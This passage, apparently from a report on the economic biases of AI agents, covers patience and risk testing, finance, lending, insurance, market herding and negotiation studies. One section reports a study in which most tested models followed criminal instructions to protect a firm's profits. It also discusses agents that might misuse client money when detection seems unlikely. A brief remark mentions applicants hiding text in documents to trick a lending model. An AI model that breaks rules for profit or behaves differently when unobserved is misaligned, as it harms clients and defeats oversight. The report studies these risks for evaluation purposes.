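High reliability means that a model gives similar answers when it sees the same prompt again. Llama 4 Scout could be perfectly reliable both as an adviser and as a player, and its offers in the two roles would still differ by 44 percentage points. So the reliability scores are consistent with the effects of role and story.

Testing 36 names also doesn't show whether the result holds in the real job, because the model always had the same role and chose between the same two payments for a user. Cook and colleagues similarly gave models 60 detailed personas, which explained less than 6% of the variation in offers for six of the seven models. Both teams found that personal details usually matter little. Only Cook and colleagues also changed the model's role and the story, and those changes mattered a lot.

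The choice of models may also matter, because leading commercial systems could be less sensitive to changes in wording than the small open models that Cook and colleagues mostly used. To settle this, researchers would have to run the patience test on the commercial models with roofs, loans and pensions in place of the $100, and with the model as both adviser and decision-maker. If the rates moved by only a fraction of a point, capability would be the likely explanation, but a shift of several points would mean the models are stable only when the user's name changes.

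The second outcome seems more likely. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 16 models Fish and colleagues tested, took different amounts of risk when Payne framed the choice as a championship game or a border dispute. But Payne measured risk-taking, and patience may change less from story to story.

### Three summaries of one project

Headline comparisons between models and people are even less stable than the models themselves. Ross's thesis and the August 2024 paper with Kim and Lo disagree about loss aversion. *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (Ross, 2024), a set of slides for a pension conference, came out between the two. The table shows how all three described the models relative to people.

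| | Thesis abstract, May | Slides, June | Paper's introduction, August | Paper's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | stronger | similar guilt, less envy | more guilt, less envy | guilt similar in the text but higher in a caption, less envy |
| Loss aversion | stronger | not stated | weaker | shown only in a chart |
| Risk aversion | weaker | weaker for gains | similar | weaker for gains |
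| Time discounting | stronger | stronger | stronger | stronger |

Neither the thesis abstract nor the paper explains why the loss aversion result changed direction. The researchers may have refitted the data, added or dropped models, or corrected a mistake. The paper's claim about "LLMs" covers only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Loss aversion (λ) is also one of five numbers fitted together, so a modest change in the others could move it past the human figure.

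The only finding that all the versions share is steeper time discounting, and other researchers have found the opposite. In the earlier study *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, GPT was more patient and more tolerant of risk than people. A buyer who reads only summaries could find support for almost any view of these models. It is safer to check which models passed the competence test, what role they had, and which human study supplied the benchmark.

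### Asking and doing

Ross and colleagues assumed that models act as they say they would, but didn't test this. Baichuan2 7B rated itself as cautious but made large bets, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

The work-allocation test by Fish and colleagues is closer to a real job. The model looks up past results with one tool, submits assignments with another and keeps notes from round to round. It also has to work out each worker's productivity from the earnings data. But Fish and colleagues didn't ask the same models in plain words how they would divide the work, so the test can't show whether a model's stated preference matches its actions. Adding that question would take little extra work.

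Testing an agent with tools can also reveal habits that asking it questions would miss. In the purchasing test, the models were told that it was critical to explore all the options thoroughly, but at the two harder levels o4-mini still tried fewer different plans than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. An agent like that could agree that a purchasing decision needs a wide search and then stop searching early.

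### Testing an agent for one job

Chen and colleagues propose certifying an AI system only for a fixed combination of model version, instructions, tools, field of work and decision rights. A buyer can apply the same idea without a regulator. The steps below use the example of the housing association, which borrows at 5% and wants an agent to approve or refuse repairs.

1. Write the reference standard before seeing any results. The association's rule is to discount at 5% a year, so the agent should approve a $100,000 repair if it prevents at least $162,889 of damage in ten years. If this step has gone wrong, two reviewers will mark the same decision differently.

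2. Build the task from old work orders, with the job's own wording and tools. Ross and colleagues' gambling prompt stated the average payoff of each gamble, which a surveyor's report would not do. If the agent's notes mention an experiment or a textbook problem, the disguise has failed.

3. Run a competence test. Tell the agent to use 5%, then show it repairs that prevent slightly more or slightly less than $162,889 of damage. An agent that can't do the sums makes errors on both sides of the line. Ross and colleagues passed a model in two of their games if more than 80% of its answers were valid, which is too low for an agent that works alone. A high score can also mean that the test is easy. In the work-allocation test, simple fixed rules scored above 90%.

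4. Vary the role, the stakes and the wording, one at a time. The agent might advise the surveyor or decide by itself, the roof might cost $10,000 or $1 million, and the order might describe damage avoided or money saved. Keep some versions away from whoever adjusts the agent. A role or wording effect appears as answers that are steady within each version but differ between versions. If the agent recognizes the exercise, its choices may stay the same even when the costs and benefits change.

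5. Sample repeatedly, and spread the samples over many wordings. Suppose the agent's discount rate typically varies by 1 percentage point between wordings and by 2 points between runs of the same wording. After 400 runs of one wording, the estimated average is still off by about 1 point, because repetition removes only the variation between runs. With 20 runs of each of 20 wordings, the error is about a quarter of a point. Plot the runs as well, because an agent like Claude 4.1 Opus, which jumped between extremes in the work-allocation test, has an average that describes none of them.

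6. Estimate the parameter and report its spread. For k wordings with n runs each, the typical error of the average is √(s²/k + e²/(kn)), where s is the variation between wordings and e the variation between runs. Report s separately, since more testing makes the average more precise but doesn't make the agent any steadier. If different formulas fit the choices equally well but give very different parameters, use the choices themselves.

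7. Compare the whole spread with the switching value. A roof that prevents $200,000 of damage has a switching value of about 7.2%. If the agent's rate averages 6.0% and varies by 1 point between wordings in the usual bell shape, it passes on average but refuses the repair in about one wording out of nine. If real work orders vary as much as the test wordings, that is about six of the association's 50 roofs, at a cost of roughly $130,000 in today's money. In the data, this failure looks like a good average with a group of refusals that share similar phrasing.

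8. Repeat the test after every change of model, instructions, tools or type of work. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that models' answers on preference tasks become more human-like as the models become larger or more advanced, so an upgrade can bring in a bias that the old version lacked. The competence score may stay the same or even improve, while the smallest amount of prevented damage at which the agent approves a repair moves from, say, $180,000 to $210,000. The agent would then refuse the $200,000 roof that its predecessor approved.

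## Financial advice, trading, lending and insurance

How much damage an economic bias can do in finance depends on what the agent may decide on its own. Among the firms that have publicly described their agents in 2026, one broker gives its agents far more freedom than the banks and insurers do.

### What agents can do with money

Since May, Robinhood (2026) has offered accounts for outside agents, separate from the customer's main portfolio. An agent can trade only with the money in its account. At launch it could trade only shares. A second service gives the agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit.

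Robinhood's own agents followed in September. According to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, customers review each trade before it goes through unless they turn this setting off. Roberts reports that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers will have access. He says a demonstration offered three models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. He also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform. That would be about 200 a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably counts more than trades.

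Lenders still leave loan decisions to people. TD, a large Canadian bank, uses an agent to read mortgage applications, calculate the applicant's income, look for discrepancies and write a summary memo (TD, 2026). This work used to take 15 hours on average and now takes less than three minutes. American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* explains that a human credit adjudicator then makes the decision. TD plans to use agents for business loans next.

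How much insurers let AI agents decide varies by task. At the American insurer AIG, agents advise the underwriters who decide which risks to cover, and can challenge their decisions (Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026) quotes the chief executive calling the agents "companions"). Reinsurance News reports that he expects agents to recommend decisions eventually, with underwriters still making the choice. Small claims are more automated. The German insurer Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 without a person. In Australia, its agents handle claims for spoiled food, nearly all for at most 500 Australian dollars, and pass any likely rejection to a human.

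### Whose risk tolerance?

Financial advice is judged against the client's own preferences, a standard reflected in law. In the United States, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given their finances, goals, time horizon and risk tolerance. European Union rules similarly require an adviser to find out how much risk a client will accept and how large a loss they could bear.

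These duties apply to advice, so they don't protect a customer who trades alone. According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting an agent isn't giving advice, and that a customer who follows one is much like someone who asked the internet or a friend. In its disclosures, the firm says that it doesn't guarantee the "suitability" of anything an agent produces and that the customer bears the losses. Roberts adds that the law is still unsettled. For now, a customer could have an agent that behaves like an adviser while no firm accepts an adviser's duty to check that its choices suit the customer.

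### How much to hold in shares

A standard formula for dividing savings between shares and a safe asset values a portfolio at its average return minus a penalty for risk. If w is the proportion in shares, μ the average return on shares above the safe asset, σ their volatility and γ the client's risk aversion, the portfolio is worth

wμ − (γ/2) · w²σ²

more than the safe asset alone. The best proportion is

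w = μ / (γσ²)

If shares have an excess return of 4% and a volatility of 16%, a client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 78% of their portfolio in shares, and a client with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 31%.

Suppose a retired teacher has savings of $200,000 and a risk aversion of 5, but her agent invests as if it were 2. The agent puts $156,250 in shares instead of $62,500. In an average year she earns an extra $3,750, but if shares fall by 40%, she loses $62,500 instead of $25,000. By the formula, the mistake is as bad for her as a guaranteed loss of $2,813 a year, and she would be better off with no shares. The opposite mistake, putting 31% in shares for a client with the same savings who should have 78%, costs the equivalent of $1,125 a year.

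Small errors do much less harm here than in a yes-or-no decision, because the portfolio changes gradually with the agent's estimate of risk aversion. If the agent wrongly estimates the teacher's risk aversion at 4.5, it puts 35% in shares, which costs her about $15 a year. An adviser's bias therefore has to be large before it matters much to one client.

Some newer models may not be cautious enough. In a stock-trading version of their test, Marks and Vollberg found that GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 picked the option with the higher average at least 99% of the time in most conditions. An agent that invested purely by averages would put all of every client's savings into shares. For the teacher, that would be as bad as losing about $6,050 a year.

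The formula leaves out the client's horizon, which matters mainly because of their other assets and when they need the money. Suppose a 30-year-old with $100,000 in savings also has a risk aversion of 5, and her secure job's future pay is worth $300,000 today. The pay resembles a safe asset, so she should hold 31% of the combined $400,000 in shares, or about $125,000, which is more than all her savings. But if she needs the $100,000 for a house in two years, most of it should stay out of shares. An agent that is told only that both women are cautious would give them the same portfolio.

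### A wrong forecast can look like boldness

An agent that puts 78% of its portfolio in shares might have a risk aversion of 2 and expect shares to beat the safe asset by 4% a year, or a risk aversion of 5 and expect them to beat it by 10%. We therefore can't infer its risk aversion from the portfolio alone.

This mistake is plausible. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a study of language models trading with one another in a simulated market, reports that the agents formed heavily extrapolative beliefs, expecting recent price movements to continue, and acted on those beliefs much more directly than people do. After several good years for shares, such an agent could buy too many for a cautious client even if it had understood her perfectly.

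A tester can separate the two causes by stating the expected return and volatility in the prompt. If the agent then puts 31% in shares for the teacher, its earlier error came from its forecast rather than its risk aversion. If it still chooses 78%, it may have the wrong risk aversion or be unable to apply the formula. A few questions with different volatilities would show which, because doubling the volatility should cut the proportion in shares to a quarter of its previous level.

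Trading profits are a much slower test. If a strategy truly beats cash by 4% a year with a volatility of 16%, it takes about 64 years of results to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. A contest of a few weeks between trading agents therefore provides almost no evidence of skill, and the winner may just have taken the largest risks. But the size of the agents' positions shows their attitude to risk within days.

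### A loan that earns 12 or loses 100

Lending decisions have a sharp threshold, unlike portfolio choices. Suppose a lender earns $12 on a $100 loan if the borrower repays and loses the full $100 otherwise. With a repayment chance of p, the average profit is 12p − 100(1 − p), so the lender breaks even when p is 89.3%. A loss-averse agent with a λ of 2.25 counts the loss as $225, so it lends only when p is at least 94.9%. It therefore refuses applicants between the two thresholds, who would be profitable on average.

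If 1,000 applicants each want $10,000 on these terms and have a 92% chance of repaying, on average 920 repay, 80 don't, and the lender makes $304,000. The loss-averse agent refuses all 1,000, so the lender misses out on this profit and 920 people who would have repaid go without a loan. The lender's records don't show these refusals as mistakes, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

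An agent would approve these applicants if its λ were below 1.38 and refuse them if it were above. Marks and Vollberg's estimates for nine models fall on both sides of that value, so the models might make different decisions about the same group, if attitudes to a gamble over a few pounds carry over to loans. At the highest estimate, 1.59, an agent would require a repayment chance of at least 93.0%. At the lowest, 0.88, it would accept 88.0%, which is below the break-even point, so it would make some loans that lose money on average.

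If the agent can set the interest rate, the same bias makes it charge more. A lender needs to charge 8.7% to break even on a borrower with a 92% chance of repaying, but an agent with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 would require 19.6%. A lender that checks only its refusal rate would miss the bias.

Many borrowers default together in a recession, so a bank might reasonably set its limit at 92% instead of 89.3%. That limit already includes a margin for recessions, so an agent that adds its own margin counts the same risk twice.

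Poor forecasting can also produce the same refusals as loss aversion. An agent with no loss aversion (λ = 1) that overstates the odds of default by a factor of 2.25 turns away the same applicants. At its approval cutoff, it believes that a borrower with a 5.1% chance of default has a 10.7% chance. To find the cause, a bank can test the agent's forecasts by asking for repayment probabilities on old loans whose outcomes the bank knows. It can then test the agent's preference by giving it the correct probabilities and asking for decisions.

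### Caution before the decision

A human adjudicator doesn't remove the bias if the agent prepares the evidence. TD's agent calculates each client's income, which often requires judgement. Chad Koziel, who works on TD's AI systems, told American Banker that fixed rules can't cover all the variation in pay stubs, rental income and blurry photographs. TD makes its agent use a calculator or spreadsheet for the arithmetic, but the agent still has to judge which income to count.

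If an applicant earned $40,000 one year and $60,000 the next, a cautious agent might report $40,000, while another might report the average of $50,000. If the bank lends up to four times income, the largest possible loan is $160,000 under the first figure and $200,000 under the second. An adjudicator who sees only the lower figure has no reason to question it. TD says the memos are more accurate than before but gives no figures. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who generally approves of the project, warned American Banker that people who check an AI model's work can get bored and miss things. He also pointed out that an applicant could hide text in a document to trick the model.

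The harm may also fall unevenly. If 30% of applicants from one district have repayment chances between 89.3% and 94.9%, and only 10% from another do, a loss-averse agent with no prejudice against either district will refuse three times as large a share of applicants from the first for no sound commercial reason. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

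### Rare losses and small claims

Selling insurance is a similar bet to making a loan, since the insurer collects a small premium and occasionally pays a large claim. But many insured losses are very unlikely, so an agent's treatment of small probabilities matters as much as its loss aversion. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 costs $1,000 on average. An agent that weights 1% as about 6% would instead put the fair price at nearly $6,000. It would drive customers away if it set premiums for an insurer, and overpay if it bought cover for a household. Marks and Vollberg tested only 50/50 gambles, so we can't infer from a good result on their test how a model would treat a 1% risk.

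An agent that handles insurance claims should be judged against the contract. If the policy covers $400 of spoiled food, the agent should pay $400, whether or not that seems fair to other policyholders. An agent biased toward compromise might pay $200, and a rule that sends rejected claims to a person might not catch a partial payment.

Allianz's rule protects claimants against the worst error, a wrongful refusal, because an overcautious agent sends more claims to staff instead of refusing them. An overgenerous agent costs the insurer money, but the small sums limit the loss. If the agents wrongly paid 5% of 10,000 claims after a storm, at 500 Australian dollars each, Allianz would lose 250,000 dollars. The company compares its systems' outputs with actual claim outcomes, which should reveal an error of that size. The rule suits small claims better than large ones, because waiting for a person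 to review a large claim could leave a family without a home.

### Do customers notice bad advice?

An experiment with 3,700 people suggests that many customers won't correct an agent's bias, even when they can approve or reject each recommendation. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), participants set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up index. Each fund was cheaper on one of two fees, but for any amount saved, one fund was cheaper overall. Participants earned more for choosing better.

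Without advice, about 64% of participants correctly chose the cheaper fund. About 87% did when an AI chatbot recommended it, but only about 34% did when the researchers instructed the chatbot to recommend the more expensive fund. Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably change its influence. Human advisers influenced participants less than the chatbot did, whether they recommended the cheaper or the more expensive fund.

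People investing smaller amounts gained the most from good AI advice. About 28% of them chose correctly on their own, compared with more than 74% with good advice. People investing larger amounts generally knew more about finance, and more than 87% of them chose correctly without help, but misleading AI advice reduced that share to below 50%.

The experiment shows that a customer's approval can be a weak check on financial advice. It doesn't show that models give bad advice without being told to, because the researchers created the bias deliberately. Customers could identify the cheaper fund with arithmetic, but it is harder to work out that 78% in shares is too much for a retired teacher. They are therefore probably even less likely to notice an unsuitable portfolio than an expensive fund.

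### What agents do in simulated markets

In early experiments, language models seemed to trade sensibly. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested them in artificial markets, some with copies of one model and some with several models competing. Prices generally stayed near the asset's fundamental value, the amount its future payouts justify. Human traders in such experiments often push prices far above that value before a crash, but the models seldom did. Most models also forecast prices better than people did.

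Two studies from April 2026 are less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that AI traders had human-like habits that affected market stability, including the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. *Machine Spirits* found that markets of language models could behave in many different ways, and that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form. It also warns that models trying to maximize their earnings may make prices more volatile.

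An agent can show the disposition effect without any loss aversion. Suppose it bought a share at $100 and expects the price to rise or fall by $20 from its current level with equal probability. If the share is now worth $120, the agent can sell for a certain gain of $20 or hold for an even chance of a $40 gain or nothing. With the usual exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses, it values the certain gain at 14.0 and the gamble at 12.8, so it sells. If the share has fallen to $80, the same figures apply to losses, and the agent keeps the share in the hope of getting back to $100. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, multiplies the value of both options in the second case, so it doesn't affect the choice. A model with a λ of 1 could therefore still hold losing shares too long, and a firm would have to look for this in the agent's trades.

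The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since results could depend on the models, the market rules and the prompts. *Dissecting AI Trading* reports that prompts can considerably change how the agents trade. A brokerage shouldn't assume from the 2025 result that its agent will trade sensibly, because its customers will write their own prompts.

### Using clients' money

Attitudes to risk could also affect whether an agent breaks the rules. As prospect theory predicts, a firm facing a sure loss might use its clients' money to gamble on a recovery. A cautious agent might refuse to help because it could be caught. But that would be a poor safeguard, since the agent might agree when detection seemed unlikely.

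Many models break rules when a company's profits are at stake. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models instructed to protect profits in a scenario involving fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and nine did so in at least 80%. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. The study didn't measure attitudes to risk, so it can't show whether more cautious models behave better.

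A firm could test whether its agent treats the rule against borrowing clients' money as a fixed limit by giving it a chance to borrow the money and varying the stated probability of getting caught. An agent that treats the rule this way refuses at every probability. If it refuses at 50% but agrees at 1%, it is weighing the expected penalty against the gain, and the safety of the clients' money depends on its attitude to risk.

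### When copies err together

Suppose 1,000 advisers each manage $10 million, and each one's proportion of shares is typically 15 percentage points too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the total held in shares is off by only about $47 million. If all the advisers are copies of one agent with the same error, the total is off by $1.5 billion. In general, the typical error of the average is

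s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where s is the typical error of one adviser, n the number of advisers and ρ the correlation between their errors. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the total is off by about $1.06 billion, and spreading the money over more advisers barely reduces that.

Each client is served just as badly whether or not other clients' agents make the same error, but a large shared error can also affect everyone else by moving prices. Robinhood's pricing may add to this risk. It plans to offer GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year and charge for the other models, so many customers could end up with the same free agent.

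Copies of the same model can move a market even when none of them is biased. In the portfolio formula, the proportion in shares is inversely proportional to the square of volatility. If volatility rises from 16% to 24%, the best proportion falls by 56% for every client, whatever their risk aversion. Agents managing $10 billion for clients like the teacher would have to sell about $1.7 billion in shares. Human advisers might follow the same formula, but they would estimate volatility differently and sell on different days. Agents that run the same model on the same data could all sell within minutes, which would raise volatility further.

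### Do language models herd?

Herding usually means copying other investors instead of relying on one's own information. In the best-known test with language models, Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory studies with AI agents in place of people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve, 2025). The agents made more rational decisions than people and relied mostly on their private information. Hansen and Lee conclude that more use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

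But they could also induce the agents to herd when copying others was the best choice. To see why copying can be best, suppose every investor gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and the price stays fixed. Two investors buy, and a third gets a hint to sell. If the first two followed their hints, there are two hints to buy and one to sell, so buying is right with 70% probability. The third investor should buy, and so should everyone after that, whatever their own hints. In 9% of cases the first two hints are both wrong, and everyone then copies the mistake. Each investor has acted sensibly, but the later purchases add no information. Hansen and Lee therefore warn that even optimal herding can affect financial stability. In other versions of the experiment, they also found that the agents had inherited some human biases.

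The more encouraging result is also limited, because thousands of agents that rely on private information will still trade in the same direction, without watching one another, if all of that information comes from the same news feed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* found that the models ended with more similar portfolio values than people did, which suggests that their strategies differed less.

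*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank paper by Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti, provides contrary evidence. According to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, the paper's simulated investors decided whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Agents that learned by trial and error tended to act together and sometimes started runs that the fund's condition didn't justify. Language models didn't start such runs, but they made different predictions about what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed.

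The two findings may both be right, because there is one answer when models value the same asset from the same facts, but many when they guess what others will do. If so, copies of a model would be most likely to trade together on public news and less likely to join a run based on fear of what other investors will do. Nobody has tested this in a real market, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, cautions that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

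### What the authorities fear

In April 2026, the Bank of England told lawmakers that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could worsen market selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In a June speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features cause agents to herd.

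Breeden also says that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thinks this could change quickly. The immediate danger from agents that trade in similar ways therefore seems limited, at least among professional traders. Retail customers may start using agents to trade before professional firms do.

Official warnings about AI in finance mostly concern risks other than agents' economic biases. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) summarizes warnings from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, and from American and Canadian regulators, who were mainly worried about high share prices, borrowing by retail investors and cyberattacks. Barr's longer list includes herd-like trading. It also includes the risk that customers' agents, while doing exactly what their principals want, could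 harm the financial system by withdrawing deposits so quickly that they speed up a bank run.

### Rating the four uses

The ratings below are judgements. They assume the agent decides alone, except in the last row, which describes the checks firms have now.

| Feature | Advice | Trading | Lending | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the switching value | Low: the share portfolio changes gradually | Moderate: many trades are close calls | High: applicants cluster near the limit | Moderate: high for accepting a risk, low for clear claims |
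| Irreversibility | Moderate: clients can switch, but may have lost money | High: nobody can undo a bad trade | Moderate: refused applicants can try elsewhere | Low for small claims, high for missing cover |
| Length of horizon | High: often decades | Low: minutes to months | High for mortgages | Low for claims, high for life insurance |
| Repetition by the same model | High | High | High | High, especially after a disaster |
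| Counterparties who can exploit the lean | Moderate: fund sellers can aim their material at the agent | High: others can trade ahead of it | Moderate: applicants can shape their documents | High: claimants can learn what it pays without question |
| Absence of a human check | High: customers approve, but follow bad advice | Moderate: approval of trades is on by default at Robinhood | Low: an adjudicator decides at TD | Low for rejections, high for small payments |

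Trading is the area most exposed to these biases today, because customers can let an agent take risks without asking for approval. Other traders can also profit from the agent's losses. If they learn that a popular agent sells whenever volatility rises, they can sell just before it does and buy back at a lower price.

Bias would probably do more harm in lending if banks let agents refuse applicants. A small bias would change many decisions, and the people harmed would not yet be the bank's customers, so they would have little chance to complain or even find out about it. Competition offers some protection, since a second lender might approve an applicant the first refused. But if both use the same model, the applicant will probably get the same answer.

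## Negotiation and purchasing

In a negotiation, whatever an agent gives away goes to the other side, which therefore has a reason to look for the agent's bias and encourage it. By contrast, when an agent misjudges how much risk a client can bear, the mistake may benefit nobody.

### How each bias changes a price

Suppose a café would pay up to $20,000 for a used oven, and a dealer would sell it for $14,000 or more. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The $6,000 between them is the surplus, and the sale price determines how the two sides divide it. At $17,000, each side gets half.

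In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining in which two sides take turns to make offers, and a deal loses value with every round of delay. Suppose the café's agent makes the first offer. It should offer the dealer just enough to make accepting as good as waiting a round and making a counter-offer. If x is the share of the surplus that the agent keeps when it proposes, y is the share that the dealer keeps when it proposes, and δ₁ and δ₂ are their discount factors per round, then

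1 − x = δ₂ · y and 1 − y = δ₁ · x

which gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.95, the agent gets 51% of the surplus and pays $16,923. If its own discount factor is 0.80, it gets 21% and pays $18,750.

A round may take an AI agent only a few seconds, and money loses almost no value in that time. The formula still gives unequal shares, because as rounds get shorter, the agent's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ is its own yearly discount rate and r₂ is the dealer's. For example, Fish and colleagues measured overall rates of 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so Gemini would get 32% of the surplus when bargaining with Claude. But the theory assumes that both sides know each other's rates and reason perfectly, so it predicts individual deals poorly. A habit of settling early is probably a bigger danger to the café than a high discount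 rate.

Risk aversion also costs money, because a cautious party has more to fear from talks breaking down. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' utilities, counting no deal as zero. If both sides are risk-neutral, they split the surplus equally. If the café's agent is strongly risk-averse and values a share x at √x, the product is √x · (1 − x), which is largest when x is one third. The café then pays $18,000 instead of $17,000. With the usual human exponent of 0.88 instead of 0.5, the agent gets 47% of the surplus and pays only about $190 too much.

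Loss aversion can make an agent stubborn instead. Suppose the dealer's agent counts any price below the $16,000 it paid for the oven as a loss. With the exponent of 0.88, it would turn down a guaranteed $15,050 for an even chance of $16,000 or $14,000, which averages $15,000.

Inequity aversion matters most when the agent is in a strong position. If the dealer reveals that it would accept $14,000, an agent that cares only about the café's money pays that price. An agent with a guilt parameter above 0.5 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula pays $17,000, giving the dealer $3,000 that the café could have kept. By contrast, an agent with an envy parameter of 1 refuses any price above $18,000, so the café may go without an oven that it would have been glad to buy for $19,000.

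### Five models with the same instructions

Real negotiators rarely know the other side's price limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a study led from Yale University, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) simulated 15,000 negotiations in which each side knew only its own limit. Each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with goods taken from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to agree.

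All the models received the same prompt template, which included advice on opening aggressively and conceding slowly. The table shows how much of the surplus each model won when a deal was possible. In the columns that include failed deals, each failed deal counts as zero.

| Model | As buyer, per deal | As buyer, with failed deals | As seller, per deal | As seller, with failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
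| o3 | 47% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 43% | 73% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 33% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 32% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 21% | 58% | 55% |

Sellers usually did better, probably because they named the first price. A typical seller opened at about twice its reservation price, and buyers countered 34% to 40% lower. A counteroffer 37% below that opening price is still about a quarter above the seller's reservation price, so many buyers must have given away part of the surplus in their first offer.

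OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its reservation price and then conceded faster than the other sellers. It still closed about 96% of the deals that were possible. As a buyer, o3 conceded the least, while Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest, ended negotiations the soonest and won the smallest share of the surplus. Despite these concessions, Flash also closed the fewest deals, at 86%. When it bought from o3, it got less than 12% of the surplus.

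These results mostly show a difference in skill. The models had the same instructions, so instructions can't explain the gaps between them. A preference for equal shares doesn't explain Flash's results well either, since Flash gave away three quarters of the surplus as a buyer but kept more than half as a seller. Flash also had no good reason to hurry, because a deal was worth as much in the tenth round as in the first.

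The clearest mistakes came in negotiations where no price could suit both sides. GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of these negotiations when the buyer was o3, and Flash did so in 9.5%. These sales violated the prompt's instructions, and neither self-interest nor a wish for equal shares would justify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoided such sales under the same pressure.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate, which provides some evidence of how a habit of conceding can arise. Learning to imitate transcripts of another model's negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then rewarded the models for results against GPT-4.1, after which the models closed more deals but lost some of the extra surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish walking away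 sensibly from accepting foolishly. A company that rewards its purchasing agent for the number of contracts it signs could make the same mistake.

### A market for office clutter

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee got $100 and was briefly interviewed about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then bargained for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

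Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that the employees knew less about. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The goods and the people stayed the same, so the comparison is fair. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given an average price of about $20. One folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

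Opus 4.5's advantage over Haiku 4.5 in bargaining is more likely due to a gap in skill than to a difference in preferences, such as Haiku being more willing to give money away. In the work-allocation test by Fish and colleagues, Opus favored equal pay even more strongly than Haiku did, and the two were about equally patient. If those tendencies had driven the bargaining, Opus should have been the softer negotiator.

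The people who lost out did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. A bad deal would be even harder to notice in an ordinary market, because nobody shows customers what a better agent would have paid.

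Some participants had asked their agents to be friendly and others to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, though the study was too small to settle this. The estimate for aggressive buyers is uncertain, and is consistent with a saving of about $3 per item, more than the benefit of having Opus as the buyer. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that instructions do affect results.

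Anthropic ran its next, larger test in September 2026, when 201 employees in six offices used agents to swap books, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article. The company told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus made a difference of about 0.12, six times as much.

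The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that the cooperative agents sometimes took books they liked less so that everyone in the exchange got something. They were following Anthropic's instructions, but this was also a bias if the employee wanted the best available novel, because the agent then had a different goal from theirs. Employees who wanted their colleagues to enjoy the swap lost nothing that mattered to them. An average loss of 0.02 is tiny, but it can include a few people who got a book they will never read.

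### Does it pay to be nice?

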